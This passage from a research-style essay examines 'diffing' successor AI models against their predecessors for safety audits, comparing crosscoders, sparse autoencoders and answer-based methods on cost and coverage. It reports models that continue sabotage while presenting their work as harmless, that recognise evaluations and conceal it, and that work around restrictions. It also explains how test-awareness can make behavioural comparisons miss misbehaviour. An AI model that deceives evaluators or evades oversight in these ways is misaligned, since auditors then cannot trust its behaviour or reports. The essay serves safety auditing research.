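Overall, the language model and the reader SAE produced hypotheses of similar accuracy, frequency and interest. Average accuracy was above 87% for the fine-tuned pairs. For the two Gemini versions, it was only 63% with the language model and 72% with the reader SAE. The language model's hypotheses were consistently more abstract. Only the language model detected that the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

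The interest ratings seem to depend heavily on wording. Both methods found the harmful advice in Qwen, but the raters gave one method's description 2.7 and the other's 4.3.

"Competitive" therefore means that a language model did about as well as a reader SAE at finding differences in text. The study did not include a crosscoder, and neither method used the internals of the models being compared. The scores cover only the differences each method proposed, so they don't measure how many it missed.

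Jiang and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for the reader SAE. The SAE revealed larger differences than their language-model methods, which used two to eight times as many tokens. Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model method and also changed the SAE method, so the ranking may depend mostly on how carefully researchers build each one. The SAE should save the most computation when there are many models to compare, because the reader processes each answer only once, while a language model has to reread the answers for every comparison.

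Kempf and colleagues also looked for the points in an answer where the two models' next-token probabilities differed most. They mainly found differences in formatting habits, such as heading style. Like amplified logits, this method requires the two models to share a vocabulary.

### Unrelated models and successive generations

Two of the pairs that Kempf and colleagues compared each consisted of a fine-tuned model and its original. They do not say how the two Gemini versions are related. The evidence on separately trained models comes from Jiang and colleagues, who compared xAI's Grok-4 with nine models, including some from other developers, on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the others and invited further conversation 46 points more often. When a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking how many had left the basket, Grok-4 pointed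 out that there was no basket and answered several possible versions of the question.

They also compared five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, by looking for latents that became more common with each generation. Newer models discussed trade-offs more often, and models from GPT-4.1 on offered personalised follow-ups. Some changes were specific to one kind of prompt. For example, newer models asked to play a character were more likely to treat objects as people, and GPT-5 almost always did.

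An auditor of a retrained successor needs this kind of comparison, and Jiang and colleagues could make it without knowing whether any of the generations shared weights. But none of these differences is an obvious safety problem. Retraining can change a model's style in almost every answer, and a ranking by frequency puts such changes at the top. An auditor would need to rank the differences by possible harm instead, or choose prompts on dangerous subjects.

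The published SAE has two drawbacks for that purpose. About 4,000 of its 65,536 latents had no description, possibly because its developer, Goodfire, had removed many of the harmful features, which a safety auditor would most want. The service that ran the SAE also accepted only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for a long agent session.

### What the answers leave out

Both methods can miss a real difference, as they did with the fine-tuned Gemma model. When the researchers asked this model questions such as what to wear to a wedding, it assumed that the user was a woman. Neither method found this assumption on the WildChat prompts. Both instead reported side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers.

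To find out why, Kempf and colleagues had a language model rate how likely each of the 1,000 prompts was to reveal the assumption, and only 57 were suitable. They generated 200 answers to each of these from both versions of Gemma, and fewer than 7% of either version's answers assumed a female user. A search through almost 20,000 WildChat prompts produced 513 highly suitable ones, but the two versions' answers to these did not differ significantly either. The diffing methods had therefore not missed an obvious pattern in the answers.

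Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption. The model might represent the user as a woman even when this doesn't affect its answer. They did not test this, and a crosscoder could miss the feature too.

Auditors can also learn little from a model's answers about why it gave them. If the successor gives a wrong answer, its text may be the same whether it made a mistake or represented the correct answer and withheld it. An auditor would respond very differently to the two cases, but neither a language model nor a reader SAE could distinguish them from the text alone.

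Comparing the models' written reasoning as well as what they tell the user can reveal differences that would otherwise be missed. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether models would continue sabotage that had begun earlier in a transcript. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued it, the model reasoned about the sabotage but presented its work as harmless, compared with 5 to 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

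### Models that suspect a test

Comparing behaviour is harder still if the models recognise that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers its tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

Telling a model that it is being evaluated can change what it writes, although a model that thinks about a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. Jiang and colleagues showed this by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming tasks, with and without a note that it was being evaluated. With the note, its answers showed structured thinking 19 percentage points more often and included formal definitions 18 points more often. These changes are harmless, and any added instruction might have caused some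 of them.

The effect on a diff can be serious if the successor suspects tests more often than its predecessor. Suppose both models behave perfectly whenever they suspect a test:

| | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects a test | 40% of runs | 80% of runs |
| Misbehaves when it suspects nothing | 10% | 25% |
| Misbehaves in the test overall | 6% | 5% |

The successor is two and a half times as likely as its predecessor to misbehave when it does not detect that it is being tested, but a comparison of the two models' behaviour shows a slight improvement.

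Suspicion of being tested does seem to differ between models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic linked an internal representation of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, an auditor cannot correct a comparison of the models' outputs for differences in suspicion.

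Discarding every transcript in which a model mentions a test would still leave those in which it recognises the test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The filter would therefore remove fewer transcripts from Opus 4.6 than from its predecessor, even though Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing such awareness.

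Written reasoning may also become less informative as models need less of it. 凤凰网科技 describes AISI tests in which GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For the earlier models tested, the limit was about six minutes.

Ordinary requests like those in WildChat probably look less like tests than honeypots do, but they also give a model fewer opportunities to do something dangerous. With access to internals, an auditor can measure how strongly the model represents its situation as a test and try to suppress that representation, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Diffing the internals without suppressing that representation may still miss a feature that causes misbehaviour, because the feature may stay inactive when the model represents its situation as a test.

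### Would comparing answers have found the copyright refusals?

Jiralerspong and Bricken unexpectedly found a copyright latent in GPT-OSS-20B. This latent is a good test of what a crosscoder adds, because the difference between the models also shows in their answers.

Comparing answers would probably have found the refusals if enough prompts had asked for copyrighted text. In the Qwen experiment, the language-model method found the dangerous advice even though the hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 held-out prompts. If 3% of the prompts had asked for lyrics or passages from novels, the refusals would likely have formed a cluster too. One such request in 1,000 prompts would not have formed a cluster. An auditor could avoid missing such a difference by writing prompts that cover many kinds of request, including some for copyrighted text, even without suspecting a difference in any of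 them.

Comparing answers would probably also have taken less computation, even with ten times as many prompts as Kempf and colleagues used. With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, their comparison required at most about two million tokens of answers per pair of models, plus the work of reading them. The crosscoder needed 100 million pairs of activations, plus the work of labelling and testing its latents.

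The crosscoder was useful mainly because it made it possible to intervene on the model. Comparing answers would have shown that GPT-OSS refused, but not how it would answer without the refusal. With the latent suppressed, the model mostly invented the lyrics. This suggests that the refusal was not the only thing keeping it from reproducing the real text, although the steering also made its answers less coherent.

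The case for crosscoders would be stronger if they found a difference between separately trained models that the models' answers do not reveal, like Gemma's hidden assumption about its user. None of Jiralerspong and Bricken's main findings is clearly such a difference. When a difference does show in the answers, an auditor could find it by comparing them, then use the crosscoder to investigate the causes. For example, if the successor refuses requests that its predecessor fulfils, the auditor can look for latents that are active on those requests and steer with them.

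## What a diff costs, and how successors are audited now

A diff can save an auditor computation and hours of human review. Jiralerspong and Bricken published figures that allow a rough estimate of both. Collecting activations for each pair of models took three H100s (Nvidia's data-centre GPUs) about 24 hours. Training each crosscoder took one H100 about 24 hours more. Labelling the latents and scoring the labels took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment.

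These figures leave out preliminary runs and tuning. They may also undercount the final runs, since the appendix mentions five crosscoders but the results describe at least seven.

### Computation

A diff takes more GPU time than a fresh audit. The auditor has to run two models instead of one, and a crosscoder for two models of equal width has about twice as many weights as an SAE with the same number of latents. Any saving in computation has to come from labelling fewer latents.

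The experiment did not make that saving, because the researchers labelled all 131,072 latents, including the shared ones, using an average of 3.8 queries each. Labelling only the 13,108 latents reserved for one model or the other would have taken about 50,000 queries. The table compares both ways of labelling with a fresh audit, assuming that the successor accounts for half the GPU time and that its own SAE would also have 131,072 latents.

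| | Diff as run | Diff with only reserved latents labelled | Fresh audit with an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours for activations | 72 | 72 | about 36 |
| GPU-hours for training | 24 | 24 | about 12 |
| Model queries | 500,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |

Suppose a GPU-hour costs $3 and a query costs 3 cents. The diff as run then costs about $290 in GPU time and $15,000 in queries, slightly more than a fresh audit. Labelling only the reserved latents cuts the total to about $1,800, or 12% of the cost of a fresh audit. These prices are guesses, but even in the cheaper version, the GPUs would be the larger expense only if a query cost less than about 0.6 cents.

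The cheaper version leaves the shared latents without labels, so an auditor who later wants to relate a steering vector or an odd answer to the dictionary has little information to work from. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed those labels to work out which latents made up the directions for evil and sycophantic behaviour.

Repeated runs would use up much of the saving. An auditor who wanted six runs, to catch latents that appear in only some of them, could reuse the stored activations but would still need 216 GPU-hours and 300,000 queries. At the same prices, this would cost about $9,650, nearly two thirds as much as a fresh audit. The auditor would also have to read six lists of reserved latents that only partly overlap.

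### Human review

The hours below assume that a person needs five minutes to read a latent's label and top passages and decide whether the latent matters. Nobody has published a measured time for this experiment, so the hours are useful mainly for comparison. The right-hand column covers only the latents that Claude flagged as possibly harmful.

| Latents to review | Number | Hours to read all | Hours to read flagged ones |
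|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the successor | 6,554 | 546 | 21 to 29 |
| Reserved for either model | 13,108 | 1,092 | 50 |
| Whole dictionary | 131,072 | 10,923 | about 500 |

One person would need about 14 weeks to read only the successor's reserved latents, and about six years to read the whole dictionary. This is the twentyfold reduction in reading time that the comparison with code review suggests. The reduction is only tenfold if the auditor also reads what the successor may have lost.

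In practice, nobody would read either list in full. Jiralerspong and Bricken judged it infeasible to go through even the readable reserved latents and left the selection to Claude, which flagged 602 of the reserved latents in the diff between Llama and Qwen, or 4.6%. A fresh auditor can use the same filter. If it flagged the same share of a whole dictionary, about 6,000 latents would remain, which is the basis for the 500 hours in the table.

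After filtering, the diff still takes a tenth of the time of a fresh audit, but the saving drops from about 9,800 hours to 450. Automated labelling and flagging therefore weaken the case for diffing. As models get better at interpreting latents, a fresh audit becomes feasible too, and it doesn't skip the latents that look familiar. Reusing labels from the predecessor's dictionary, where they fit, would shorten the fresh audit further.

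### When a diff stops being cheaper

A flagged latent usually takes longer to deal with in a diff than in a fresh audit, because the auditor also has to find out whether the other model really lacks it. Let $c$ be the time this takes altogether, as a multiple of the time for reading one latent in a fresh audit. Let $\rho$ be the share of the dictionary that is really exclusive to one model, and $f$ the share of reported differences that are false. If the diff misses nothing, the list contains $\rho/(1-f)$ of the dictionary, and:

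$$\frac{\text{review time for the diff}}{\text{review time for a fresh audit}}=\frac{c\,\rho}{1-f}$$

With $c$ = 2, the diff saves review time only if the list covers less than half the dictionary. The table gives the diff's review time as a percentage of a fresh audit's. The dash marks a combination that would need more latents than there are.

| Really exclusive | No false differences | 50% false | 75% false | 90% false |
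|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 5% | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 10% | 20 | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| 20% | 40 | 80 | 160 | – |

A high rate of false differences matters little when the list is short. Minder and colleagues found that 98% of the exclusive latents in one Qwen pair were false, but there were only 59 to check, which would take about ten hours at ten minutes each. At the same rate, two models that differ in several per cent of their latents would produce too many false differences to check. In the two small models that Chaudhari and colleagues trained separately, the exclusive latents made up 18% of the dictionary, so reviewing them would take about 36% as long as a fresh audit. The 18% figure depends on very loose cut-offs, and a real successor might differ from its predecessor by much less or much more.

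The formula doesn't apply to a dedicated feature crosscoder, where the researcher fixes the length of the list. With 10% of the dictionary reserved and $c$ = 2, the review takes 20% as long as a fresh audit, whatever the false rate. If the false rate is high, the auditor finds less in that time. Checking the 602 flagged latents for ten minutes each would take about 100 hours. The diff between Llama and Qwen produced five main findings, or about 20 hours per finding, though other flagged latents may have been real differences too.

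The estimate so far has counted no time for the shared latents, which is right for screening. For certification, the auditor also has to test whether the 117,964 shared latents have the same function in both models. Handling the reserved latents at $c$ = 2 takes as long as 26,216 readings, which leaves time for 104,856 more before the diff takes as long as a fresh audit. The diff is then faster only if the auditor can test a shared latent in less than about four and a half minutes. Steering two models and comparing their answers by hand would probably take longer.

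A model could do most of this work. The exclusivity score compares two models on three prompts at 11 steering strengths, so it needs 66 answers per latent. Applying it to every shared latent would require 7.8 million answers, totaling up to 1.6 billion tokens, and about 350,000 queries to rate them. This is feasible for models with 8 billion parameters. But adding the 50,000 queries for the reserved latents brings the total to about 400,000 queries, not far below the 500,000 for a fresh audit. The three open-ended prompts would also miss any change that appears only in particular situations.

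Testing a random sample takes less work, but it can easily miss rare changes, and a single changed latent could be enough to make a model dangerous. If an auditor tests 300 shared latents and all of them behave the same way in both models, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the shared latents have changed, but 1% is still nearly 1,200 latents. To be equally confident that fewer than ten have changed, the auditor would have to test about 30,500 and find no changes.

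### An extrapolation to frontier models

No published figures exist for a crosscoder diff of two separately pretrained frontier models, so this estimate is an extrapolation. Suppose each model uses 20 times as many parameters per token as the 8-billion-parameter models and is three times as wide, and that the auditor wants ten times as many latents and ten times as much text. If compute grows in proportion, collecting activations would take 14,400 GPU-hours and training the crosscoder would take 7,200. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs could do both in about a day.

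Labelling the whole dictionary would take 5 million queries. At the same flagging rate, people would have to check about 6,000 reserved latents. At ten minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or two and a half weeks for ten reviewers. The real figure could be much higher, because long agent sessions take more computation to process and the behaviour in them is harder to judge from short passages. Even so, reviewers' time would probably limit such a diff before GPU time did.

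### How Anthropic assesses a successor

Since February 2026, Anthropic's regular Risk Reports have covered its models as a group, while the system card for a new model describes what that model changes. For example, a section of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview diffs the argument about risk, rather than the model's internals, by describing how the model "affects or changes the analysis from our most recent Risk Report".

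Each successor is tested afresh. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it wrote that the model did not advance its capability frontier, but it still tested the model's risk in several areas. It rated the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Reusing the verdict on Sonnet 4.6 would have missed that increase.

Safeguards carry over to a successor more readily. Anthropic kept Fable 5's biological safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, after new tests placed the new model below the next capability threshold. The company expressed some uncertainty about that judgment. In cybersecurity, where the new model was more capable, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers that block dangerous requests.

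Old assessments can also change for reasons unrelated to the new model's weights. The same system card raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. If a company had certified a successor only as no worse than its predecessor, an incident that discredited the predecessor's assessment would undermine the successor's too.

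Experience with earlier models also forms part of the argument that the current ones are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be both pervasive and still unknown in the models it covers. Four arguments support this conclusion:

| Basis of the argument | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | unlikely |
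| Experiments with deliberately adversarial training | somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | unlikely |

Experience with earlier models thus gets the same rating as the assessment of the models themselves. If the company trains a successor in much the same way as its predecessors, their record is some evidence about the successor, even if it is trained from scratch and shares no weights with them.

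But the arguments are not independent, because Anthropic knows its earlier models largely through the same kinds of assessment. A form of misalignment that these assessments cannot detect would therefore weaken both of the stronger arguments. The report lists as limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that their capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which is when a predecessor's record would help least.

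Many of the conclusions compare a new model with earlier ones. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model so far, but also as more capable than any earlier model and used more autonomously. Like Claude Opus 4.6, it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. This behavior could do more damage in Mythos Preview because the model was better at working around restrictions. A diff that matched the features behind the behavior in both models would have missed the greater potential for damage.

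Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises this way of judging each model by its distance from the last. In a biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided Mythos 5.2 was still below its next biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what number would have crossed the threshold, and doubts the method will give warning before a later model makes a step change. The objection applies equally to diffs of internals, since small differences between successive models, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

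Anthropic examines internals again for each new model, at least for some questions. The test-awareness figures that cheema cites for Mythos 5.2 and three earlier models can be compared across generations without matching latents, because measuring each model requires only readouts of its own activations. However, this works only for properties that someone has decided to measure, and the main reason for diffing is to find properties that no one has.

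### Rules on relying on an earlier model

The European Commission's code of practice, which lets companies keep those parts of a model's earlier assessment that are still appropriate, also has a rule for comparing two models. A company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The reference model must itself have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared, and the company must know enough about how it works. The newer model must meet three conditions:

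- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- It has no known differences, for example in architecture, capabilities or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk.

A company that meets these conditions can skip independent outside evaluators for that risk. The conditions don't require shared weights, so a model retrained from scratch could qualify. But most successors are meant to be more capable than their predecessors, so the benchmark condition would usually rule them out for risks that grow with capability.

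A diff could matter most for the condition about known differences. As worded, the condition covers only differences the company knows of, so a company that never compares the two models' internals has fewer to report. Finding a new feature for deceiving evaluators would make it harder to rely on the old assessment, but finding no differences should not make it much easier, because a crosscoder can miss a lot.

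### The next pretraining run

An outside auditor could run a diff only with access to both models' activations, which companies rarely give. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic CEO Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He had earlier described such evaluators as having employee-like access, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could diff two models themselves if that access includes activations.

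They may soon have a suitable pair. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. If the run starts from new random weights, as pretraining normally does, it will produce a frontier successor that isn't descended from the models Anthropic has already audited.

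Some of the work on a diff could begin before the successor exists. Auditors could choose the comparison text, including agent sessions and rare languages, run the predecessor on it and store the activations. They could also run the missing control, a comparison of two small models that differ only in their random seed.
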